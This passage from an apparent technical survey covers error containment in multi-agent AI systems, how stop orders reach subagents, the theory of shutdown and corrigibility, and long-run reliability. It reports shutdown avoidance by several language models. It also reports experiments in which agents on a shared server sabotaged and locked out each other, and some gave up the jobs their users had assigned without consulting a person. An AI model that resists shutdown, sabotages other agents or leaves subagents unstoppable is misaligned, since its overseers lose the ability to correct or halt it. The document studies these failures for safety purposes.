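A supervising layer reduces error amplification only to the extent that it catches errors. Tiered Agentic Oversight, a medical safety system that passes harder cases up through tiers of agents, absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors, so most still got through. That best-case rate would lower the failure rate in the three-agent example above from 27.1% to 21.1%, which is a useful gain.

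The type of error makes a difference. The table shows how often Kim and colleagues found three types of error in each arrangement.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Errors that build up in calculations | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |

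An orchestrator was best at catching omissions, which it can notice by comparing a result with the plan. It was worse at catching faulty calculations, which usually look reasonable unless someone repeats them. The swapped invoice dates are closer to a faulty calculation than to an omission.

Some evidence also suggests that larger models agree with each other more and correct each other less. If so, a stronger model could make fewer mistakes and still be a worse check on copies of itself. Anthropic saw similar conformity between agents. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a shared project. In another, agents that had no way to coordinate sent 2.4 million requests to a job queue, which accepted 117. Each agent's plan may have seemed sensible on its own, but they all chose it at once. As with voting, second opinions from the same model add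 less than the number of agents suggests.

Two other experiments by Anthropic give a more mixed picture of newer models. In the first, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using overlapping reports from four sources. One source sometimes lied, and nobody had warned the agent of this. As the lies became more frequent, the newer model Mythos 5 was still right about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Larger models are not always more trusting, at least when reports overlap enough to expose a false one.

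In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each fact that favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This supports the argument that splitting creates errors, because no agent had a false fact and most of the other models' groups still reached the wrong conclusion. A supervisor would have caught the mistake only by asking each agent what it alone knew.

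### Agents with conflicting orders on one server

Subagents can also spoil each other's work even when each does exactly what it was told. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. The company ran 120 trials per model, each lasting up to four hours.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some trials ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realized that their orders conflicted, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

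Mythos 5, the newest model, did best, with 98% of its trials ending in a truce. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Some truces came only after damage, when Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview had locked the other agents out and later restored their access. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents also reached a truce without leaving the decision to a person. They held a speed contest between their versions, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned them.

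The set-up was deliberately extreme, since the agents could not all carry out their orders and each had enough control of the server to shut out the rest. A competent orchestrator would not normally give three subagents incompatible jobs, but smaller conflicts are more likely. In the invoice job, one subagent might be told to keep the original dates for the auditors while another is told to overwrite them.

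Checking each subagent's result would not find this kind of error, because each program could be a good one in the language requested. The instructions conflict with each other, so the orchestrator has to compare subtasks before starting them and look for any that change the same thing in incompatible ways. If it missed a conflict, narrower permissions would limit the damage, for example by preventing one agent from disabling another's account, whatever it concludes about the other's motives.

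### Boundary checks that stop errors

The experiments support boundary checks, but only those that can stop a result from being passed on. Xie and colleagues built a layer that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it blocks the message and prompts the sender to correct it. In its strictest setting, the layer also checks every uncertain claim against a knowledge base. Across three frameworks, this setting kept a planted error out of the final result in 94% of runs.

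With message blocking removed and detection left in place, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Warnings had almost no effect if the agents could ignore them. Compared with the full system, removing detection lowered the share of runs that ended without the error to 14.4%, and judging whole messages instead of single claims lowered it to 40.0%, though with very large differences between runs.

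Blocking can also stop good work. Another safeguard in the same tests kept the error out of the result 79% of the time but produced a usable, correct result in only 11% of runs. Developers need to count completed jobs as well as contained errors. The strict setting completed 93% of runs and used about 57,600 tokens per success. A lighter setting, which labeled uncertain claims and passed them on, completed 88% of runs and used about 21,200 tokens per success. The extra checking is easier to justify before an import or an email than before a search.

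These results depend on checking against a source of truth that the agents don't control. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the tests, and a company's records will rarely be as complete. For the invoice dates, the old system's display would be a good enough source.

### An experiment to decide between splitting and not splitting

None of these studies separates the effect of splitting work from the effect of checking it. Kim and colleagues came closest because they matched computing budgets, but only some of their teams checked intermediate results, and the single agent had no equivalent check. A better test would use the same model, plan and token budget in four arrangements:

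| | No boundary checks | Boundary checks |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Does all the subtasks in one context | The same, with a test after each subtask |
| **Several agents** | Each subtask has its own subagent | The same, with a test before each handoff |

The tests would have to be identical in both rows and have access to the original data. Some tasks should have separate subtasks, like the financial research, and others should have later steps that depend on earlier ones, like the planning game. Most errors should be the agents' own, since planted ones may be more or less convincing than real mistakes. A few planted errors would still be useful, because researchers would know where each one started and could count how many other subtasks it changed.

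The experiment would also have to be large. If about half of all runs succeed, detecting a difference of five percentage points with 80% probability takes roughly 1,570 runs of each arrangement. Kim and colleagues used between 20 and 100 tasks per configuration, which is enough to detect the large effects in finance and planning but not a five-point difference.

If several agents with checks succeeded more often than one agent with the same checks, and their errors changed fewer other subtasks, the separate contexts would be helping to contain errors. If the single agent did as well, the benefit would come from the checks, and a developer could get it without the extra agents. The result may well differ between the two kinds of task, in which case an orchestrator should decide for each branch whether to use separate agents.

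## Whether a stop order reaches every subagent

Boundary checks miss some errors, so people sometimes need to stop a branch that is already running. To do this, the stop order must reach every subagent and outside service working for the branch. An orchestrator that can start its own subagents might start some that no stop order affects.

### Work that outlasts the orchestrator

Suppose the invoice orchestrator hands 400 reminders to a mail service at 9:59, and the service sends 40 a minute. At 10:00 the accountant notices a wrong due date and stops the orchestrator. By then 40 reminders have gone out. The mail service has already accepted the other 360 and can send them without the orchestrator, so it finishes the list at 10:09.

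Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list other things that can outlast the process that created them, including scheduled jobs, reservations, tasks delegated to other agents and the credentials those agents hold. The person who stops a job usually sees only indirect signs that it is over:

| What the accountant sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator's process has ended | The mail service sends the reminders it has accepted |
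| A subagent has confirmed the cancellation | A request it sent earlier creates another record |
| The orchestrator's access token no longer works | A subagent continues with its own token |
| The billing system and the mail service both report no waiting work | A message travelling between them arrives |

Even a confirmed cancellation guarantees little. The protocols MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which passes tasks between agents, both treat cancellation as a request that the recipient tries to carry out.

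### Late actions in six agent frameworks

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. Khan argues that their names and documentation lead people to expect that a run will have no further effects once someone cancels it or its time runs out, and that nothing requiring approval will happen while a run waits for it. The frameworks' developers never formally promised this.

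The tests used tiny workflows without a language model. Each "effect" was a log entry, so Khan could tell whether it came before or after the stop.

| Framework | Acts after cancellation | Acts after the deadline | Another branch acts during an approval pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
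| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | Yes | Has no approval step before actions |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The actions that occurred after a cancellation came from tools that the framework couldn't interrupt. In the five Python frameworks, these tools ran in a separate thread. The framework stopped waiting for the tool and reported the run as cancelled, but the tool kept running until it finished. Three of these frameworks also had tests with tools that Python can interrupt, and those tools stopped properly. The OpenAI framework rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so a developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

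Khan ranks late actions as less serious than the approval problem because each involves only the action already in progress. But a single action could still affect 400 customers if the invoice agent sends all its reminders in one call.

The approval problem arises because the pause suspends only the branch that asked for approval. Suppose one subagent asks the accountant to approve the reminders while another posts the monthly totals to the company's accounts. The accountant sees the wrong dates and refuses, but the second subagent has already posted totals based on them. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, actions in the same step as the approval request always went ahead during the pause (577 of 577). Actions in later steps (0 of 331) and actions that depended on the approval (0 of 363) never did.

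Khan then let real models choose the actions in LangGraph, on three tasks that tend to trigger the problem. An action went ahead during the pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model requested the two actions together, LangGraph carried out the second without waiting, so the differences came entirely from how often each model did this.

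These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. On customer-service tasks that Khan had not written, models mostly made one change at a time, although GPT-4o requested two together in 9 of 52 cases. Newer models may group their actions differently, but the framework results don't depend on the model. Khan also found 13 public reports of related faults, including two in which cancelled work continued.

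Durable execution, which lets an agent resume after a crash, solves only part of this. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which works this way, and Temporal didn't repeat completed actions. But a cancelled tool still acted unless it regularly reported back to Temporal, which uses those reports to deliver the cancellation. Developers can therefore make long-running tools much easier to stop by having them check for cancellation as they work.

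### A gate in front of every action

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before a tool carries it out. Every request names the run it belongs to and the particular action. The gate handles it in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
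4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A tool that is still running after a cancellation can reach the gate but gets no further. With SoundGate in place, no action went ahead during a pause in any of the 1,200 live runs, and each check took about a millisecond. The gate controls only actions that go through it, so Khan also had the operating system block each tool's network connections to anything else. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

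SoundGate would not have stopped the 360 reminders, because it would have released the list at 9:59, before anyone had cancelled anything. Khan counts an email as done once the tool hands it over for delivery. Stopping emails after that point requires a cancellation check inside the mail service.

### Stopping everything that relies on one request

Zhu and Wang's protocol puts checks at that point. They call its goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, here the accountant's request to move the invoices. The branch is quiescent when no agent or service can use that grant to authorise anything new. The protocol works as follows:

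1. **Cut the authority.** A central ledger retires the accountant's grant. From then on, no agent can use it to start a subagent or issue a credential.
2. **Find the work that relies on it.** Every task, credential, queued message and scheduled job has a record of the grant it is using.
3. **Block new effects where they would land.** The billing system, the mail service and every other service involved put up a fence, which refuses any action that relies on the retired grant.
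4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has a unique identifier. The coordinator matches each one sent before the cut with a single outcome: accepted, refused or expired.
5. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "stopped" if every service has reported and nothing is left over, "not stopped" if the coordinator knows of work that can still act, and "unknown" if information is missing or contradictory.

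The cut alone would not stop the reminders, because the mail service needs no new authority to send them. If the service checks the grant before each email and its fence takes effect 30 seconds after the cut, it might send 20 more reminders in that time and refuse the other 340. The "stopped" verdict includes a record of those 20, so the accountant knows which extra customers need a correction.

If the mail service instead checks the grant only when it accepts a list, all 360 reminders count as accepted before the fence, and the protocol can report "stopped" while they are still going out. This fits Zhu and Wang's definition, since no new effect can follow, but an accountant could easily misread it. The point at which a service makes its last check therefore matters, as well as whether it has a fence. Holding reminders in an outbox helps because the harness can make the last check itself,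 just before each email leaves.

The identifiers in step 4 account for messages that neither side can see. The billing system might report that it has nothing to send and then send a message, and the mail service might report that it has nothing waiting just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but neither would include the message. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

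If a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, the coordinator can't tell whether an email is still waiting to be sent, no matter how long it waits. Any rule that changed the service's status from "unknown" to "stopped" would therefore sometimes be wrong.

### Tests and limits of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 scripted cases on a local system. In the main comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action when the cancellation arrived. The worker confirmed the cancellation but still attempted the action.

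| What the controller did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the work | 2 | Went ahead in both |
| Cancelled it and cut the authority | 1 | Went ahead |
| Cancelled it, cut the authority and put up a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also held after a restart and when a process had loaded an old copy of the ledger before the cut. Two cases with missing information correctly produced "unknown". A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 logs that the team had altered to break the rules.

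In the comparison, the fence was the part that stopped a late action. The comparison is weak evidence about live systems, because its "effects" were entries in a local record and no outside service took part. A real mail service would have to recognise the retired grant, list its pending work and issue receipts. The coordinator would also need a complete list of the services involved, and the verdict would stay "unknown" if even one of them did not cooperate.

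Many of those services belong to other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several govern under shared rules, and systems with no central authority. An organisation can impose controls on the whole system by itself only in the first kind. The invoice company could put a fence in software it runs, but it would need the mail provider's cooperation to put one in the mail service.

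### Work that another job still needs

A simpler way to stop a branch is to cancel everything below the stopped orchestrator. This works if each subagent serves only that orchestrator, but agents can share subagents. Suppose the currency subagent also looks up exchange rates for the payroll job, which a different manager started. Cancelling everything below the invoice orchestrator would delay people's pay. Leaving the subagent running could let it finish invoice work that the accountant wanted to stop.

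Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids both problems by recording which grants would be enough to authorise a piece of work, as well as which one it is using. There are three cases:

- If a lookup uses only the payroll grant, it continues unaffected.
- If either grant would be enough and the lookup is using the invoice grant, it can switch to the payroll grant. The switch happens in a single step, covers only the remaining work and adds no permissions.
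- If an action needs both grants, it stops when either of them ends.

The switch must be explicit, or the subagent could keep using the retired invoice grant just because somebody else still needed the subagent. The tests included one successful switch and one action that needed both grants, which the system refused when the worker presented only one. Explicit switching requires more record-keeping, since every piece of shared work must list all the grants that could support it.

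### Why an agent might start an unstoppable subagent

These mechanisms work only if each subagent is connected to them. An agent that can write and run code could start a process without that connection, perhaps only because leaving out the stop function takes less work. Researchers have therefore asked what would give an agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. It adds that a corrigible agent should create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Nested plans need this requirement because a single subagent that isn't corrigible can make a stop order fail.

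Soares and colleagues studied agents that choose whatever action gives them the highest expected score. Such an agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't score any more points afterwards. A method called utility indifference removes this reason by compensating the agent. Let V_N be the score the agent expects if nobody ever presses the stop button, and V_S the score it expects from following its shutdown instructions. When someone presses the button, the agent receives an extra V_N − V_S, so its total is

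V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N.

Pressing the button no longer changes the total, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But V_S, the term that would count the harm from an unstoppable subagent, has cancelled out, so the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. If stoppable and unstoppable subagents require the same resources, the agent has no preference between them. If the unstoppable one requires slightly fewer, the agent chooses it.

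Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets the goal that an agent should keep its shutdown function and preserve the same behaviour in any subagents it builds. An agent that cares about the outcome after a shutdown has a reason to do this, but it also has a reason to influence when the shutdown happens.

### Holtman's second assembly line

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, demonstrates this conflict with a simulated car factory. An agent runs the factory and can build ten cars per time step. Each petrol car scores 2 points and each electric car scores 1. The public eventually decides against petrol cars and presses a button, after which each new petrol car scores −2. The agent can also build only nine cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for the button to be pressed earlier or later.

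Holtman then lets the agent build a second assembly line, which a subagent runs and which makes only petrol cars. The agent can choose a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that never stops, at the same cost. The simulation compared four versions of the agent, all with perfect foresight:

| Version of the agent | Subagent it builds | Lobbies to delay the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Stoppable | Yes |
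| Full compensation | Either | No |
| Full compensation and a penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the compensation | Stoppable | A little |

Without compensation, the agent predicts that an unstoppable line would lose 20 points at every step after the press, so it builds a stoppable line. Because it also predicts its own losses, it lobbies for a later press. Full compensation removes its reason to lobby, but also its reason to prefer the stoppable line.

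Holtman's repair adds a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the factory is in a state from which an agent following the shutdown instructions would expect to score less than 5. With an unstoppable second line, such an agent could at best earn 10 points per step from electric cars while losing 20 from petrol cars. Holtman discounts later points by 10% per step, so the long-run total is about −100, which triggers the penalty. With a stoppable line, the agent loses 10 points in the first step and gains 10 in each later one, for a total of about 80. The penalty depends on the state of the factory, not on when the public presses the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

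The repaired agent still plans as if the button will stay unpressed, so it sends the stop signal only after the press. The version without compensation sends it just before. The signal takes one step to reach the subagent, so under the repaired agent the second line makes ten more petrol cars in the meantime. The delay could be longer in deep trees. If each level passed on a stop order one step after receiving it, a subagent five levels down would keep working for five steps.

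Giving the agent only 90% of the compensation also leads it to build a stoppable line, because it then gives some weight to what happens after the button is pressed. For the same reason, it lobbies a little.

The penalty also doesn't cover some subagents. Suppose the second line makes only petrol engines. The shutdown instructions count finished cars, so an engine line that never stops doesn't lower the score, and none of the four versions has a reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects agents to keep control of most subagents anyway, because their plans may change and stoppable subagents are easier to redirect. This is plausible for an orchestrator that often revises its plan, but Holtman assumes it without proving it.

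Holtman also suggests making stoppable components require fewer resources than any others available. For language-model agents, the equivalent would be a harness whose standard way of starting a subagent includes the stop function.

### Planning for both possible orders

Another method, causal indifference, makes the agent prepare for a stop order without giving it a reason to influence whether one comes. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit it to Jessica Taylor, who proposed it in 2016. The agent scores each plan in two imagined situations, one in which the person orders a stop and one in which they don't, and chooses the plan with the highest sum:

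E[R_N | do(no stop order)] + E[R_S | do(stop order)].

R_N is the score for normal work, R_S is the score for shutting down properly, and E is the expected value. "Do" means the calculation fixes the order from outside, so the agent can't raise its score by making a stop order less likely.

Suppose finishing the invoice job is worth 10 points, an unstoppable subagent saves 1 point of effort, and the agent loses 100 points if anything keeps running after a stop order. The two methods then score the choice differently:

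| Method | Stoppable subagent | Unstoppable subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | 10 | 11 |
| Causal indifference | 10 + 0 = 10 | 11 − 100 = −89 |

Utility indifference works only if the agent can still shut everything down no matter what it did earlier. Causal indifference needs only one available plan that keeps shutdown possible, because the agent then has a reason to choose such a plan. But it gives the agent no reason to provide the information a person needs to decide whether to stop the agent.

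### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt also define the conditions under which a person's power to stop an agent protects them. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** whenever the person orders a shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person orders a shutdown whenever continuing would have a worse expected outcome, given what the person knows.
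- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the person below a neutral level of well-being.

An agent that meets all three conditions won't harm the person on average. When shutting down is better, a vigilant person orders it and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down, so the overall outcome is at least as good as if the agent always shut down. The caution condition makes always shutting down acceptable.

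Each condition could fail in the invoice job. Obedience fails if the import subagent keeps creating records after the accountant orders a stop. Vigilance fails if the accountant sees only the converted dates and has no reason to doubt them. Caution fails if the agent has locked the old system and imported half the records, because stopping then leaves the company without a usable set of invoices. Pausing only at a safe point helps with the last problem.

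Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have shut down too. Their guarantee is therefore relevant to nested plans, but it assumes that a stop order can reach every subagent. It also requires perfect obedience. They prove that if there is any chance the system will keep running after a stop order, the person would be worse off than with a shutdown under some possible set of preferences.

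They also point out that the definition of shutdown needs more work. Switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has outsourced its work could achieve little. They would prefer the agent to end its influence and hand control back responsibly. Their method for building such an agent requires knowing what the person values, and an agent that fully knew this would need instructions much less.

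### Results about a single agent

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent is unsure whether an action would help the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide. If u is the value of the action to the person, acting is worth E[u] and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than the value of either other option.

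Suppose there is a 60% chance that the reminders are right and worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that they are wrong and worth −10. Sending them is worth 2 points on average. Letting the accountant decide is worth 6, because the accountant stops them if they are wrong. If the accountant makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting the accountant decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 when e is above 40%. Carey and Everitt report that later work found such an agent may ignore instructions if the person is less rational or if its initial beliefs are inaccurate.

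The game has one agent and one switch, and the agent can't create subagents. The same reasoning suggests, but doesn't prove, that an uncertain orchestrator would have reason to let people stop its subagents, since human judgement could improve the result there too. That reason disappears once the orchestrator is certain that the work is wanted.

A 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong calls an agent that learns from experience safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. If the accountant often interrupts imports on Fridays, an agent without this property might conclude that Friday imports go badly and start avoiding them. Q-learning, a standard learning method, has the property as long as the agent keeps exploring enough. Q-learning calculates each action's value as if the agent will take the best available action next, even when an interruption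 forces a different one.

In this model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own actions. A subagent that kept running would be part of the agent's environment, so the result doesn't show that the interruption would reach it. Carey and Everitt describe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, and it has a similar gap. The interruptions give an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it no reason to keep its subagents stoppable.

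### Evidence from language models

These results concern idealised agents that maximise a score, and language models may behave differently. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that agents may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, so they won't necessarily resist shutdown even when staying active would benefit them.

Thorstad also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In separate tests at Google DeepMind, explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated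 the behaviour. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance, at least in this task.

Both experiments measured whether a model accepted its own shutdown. A model could accept it and still leave a subagent running, perhaps because nobody had told it that the order covered subagents. To test this directly, researchers could give an orchestrator two ways to start a subagent, one of which included a stop function but took more work. They could then vary the extra work to measure how much effort the model would spend to keep its subagents stoppable.

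Developers can already make stopping a branch depend much less on the orchestrator's incentives if the harness itself starts and registers every subagent and their actions must pass through a gate. Outside services would still need their own way to stop work they have already accepted.

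## Whether containment holds over long operations

Most of the experiments described so far lasted from a few steps to a few hundred. The main exception is MAKER, which ran for a million moves. Some agents now work for days. In runs that long, a check that rarely misses an error will still miss some, and an instruction given at the start has more chances to get lost.

### How long a task can be

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the simple model in which every step has the same chance p of success, and worked out how many steps a task can have for a chosen success rate s. Setting pᴴ equal to s and solving for H gives the horizon length:

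H = ln s / ln p.

The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. It gives these lengths, in steps:

| Accuracy per step | 50% of tasks succeed | 80% succeed | 99% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, and in general halving the error rate roughly doubles it. But the horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is low for a job like moving invoices. A company that wanted 99% of such jobs to succeed could rely on an agent with 99.9% per-step accuracy for only about ten steps.

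Boundary checks extend the horizon by reducing the number of errors that get through. Let ε be the error rate per step and c the share of errors that the check catches, and suppose the agent retries until a result passes. Each attempt is right with probability 1 − ε, wrong and missed with probability ε(1 − c), or wrong and caught with probability εc, which leads to another attempt. The share of accepted results that are wrong is therefore

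ε(1 − c) / (1 − εc).

For an agent that gets 99% of steps right, a check on every step has this effect:

| Errors caught | 10-step task succeeds | 5,000-step task succeeds | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | Almost never | 69 steps |
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.6% | 687 steps |
| 99% | 99.9% | 60% | About 6,860 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 95% | About 68,600 steps |

A developer who tested the check that catches 90% of errors on ten-step tasks would see 99% of them succeed and might reasonably trust it. On 5,000-step tasks, the same check would almost always miss at least one error. Success rates on short tasks are nearly the same whether a check catches 90% of errors or 99.9%, so developers need to measure the catch rate directly, for example by planting errors.

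### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the necessary facts, so the test measured only whether the model could keep carrying out simple steps.

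All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% to produce that result, far higher than the rate on the first turn, so the models were becoming less accurate as they went on.

Either the growing context or the mistakes in it could explain the decline. To separate the two, the team replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

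Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, so length had some effect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Since the researchers inserted the errors themselves, this is good evidence that mistakes in the context cause new ones. Rahman and colleagues found that errors cluster in real runs, but that could not show causation, because a difficult stretch of a task can also produce several errors in a row.

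Large models also showed the effect. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when there were no errors in their history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another.

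Qwen3 models that reason before answering avoided the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have favored solving the task over continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The harness also removed their earlier reasoning from the context, and their reasoning for each new turn did not refer back to old answers.

The team tried two remedies for models without this protection. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3 12B, the only model they tried it on, and shorter windows helped more. Dropping older turns suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters. Asking models to recheck their work at every turn helped Gemma3 models early on, but the checking filled their contexts sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply.

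These results support giving each subtask a fresh context, at least for models that don't reason before answering. The argument is weaker for reasoning models, though the evidence comes from a single family of models and a simple task. A fresh context removes the pattern of mistakes but not their results. The currency subagent in the invoice job could start with an empty history and still receive a file of wrong dates.

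Retries need some care for the same reason. If the harness leaves the failed attempt in the context, the agent may repeat it, but removing all of it may leave the agent without the information it needs to avoid the same failure. Keeping only a short note on what failed is a reasonable compromise.

### Long runs that derail

The formula treats each mistake as fatal, but real agents recover from many mistakes and then sometimes fail completely. This pattern appears in Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of bad decisions and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up.

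Other studies in the survey also found that failures are unevenly distributed. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 16,758 coding-agent runs by stage and found that failures clustered at one stage. *Strained Coherence* (2026) found measurable signs of trouble in the records of coding agents before the agents failed. Chen and colleagues conclude that it is useful to start by assuming errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, but that long runs tend either to go well or to derail, for reasons nobody can yet predict reliably.

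Dividing a job into subtasks can limit the damage from an error. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of derailing at each step and never recovers by itself. Over 1,000 steps, it derails 39% of the time. If the harness checks only at the end and restarts the whole job after a failure, the job takes an average of 1,649 steps. If it checks after every 50 steps and restarts only the failed subtask, the average is 1,025. This saving requires that the check detects a derailed subtask, that the subtask can restart cleanly, and that the failed attempt had no outside effects.

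Checks on single actions may not detect a loop. An agent that keeps searching for the same invoice makes a valid search each time, so every action would pass. A limit on the steps or time for each subtask would stop the loop without having to judge individual actions. The harness could also compare the number of finished records with the number expected by that point.

### METR's measurements of task length

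METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Horizons have grown quickly:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
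| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About one work week |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests had few tasks that long. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, it was followed by an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* by Faisal (2026), which cites a report in The Information that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

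The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions tried. But a consistent error in the human times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

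A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean that an agent can safely run unattended for a week. The horizon is also shorter at success rates above 50%. If the constant-error formula held, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 13 hours at 80% and 35 minutes at 99%. METR does not measure the 99% horizon, because that would take many more very short tasks.

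METR's results also show that the formula fits poorly. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result in all six runs that METR normally does per task. Simple retries would not have helped with the third that GPT-5 always failed, however good the check.

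METR also distinguishes long tasks from collections of short ones. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide the work. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Errors are harder to contain in such a task because later steps depend heavily on earlier ones.

Progress has been slower on work that software can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Boundary checks are hardest to write for this kind of work, so agents may make more errors where a harness catches fewer.

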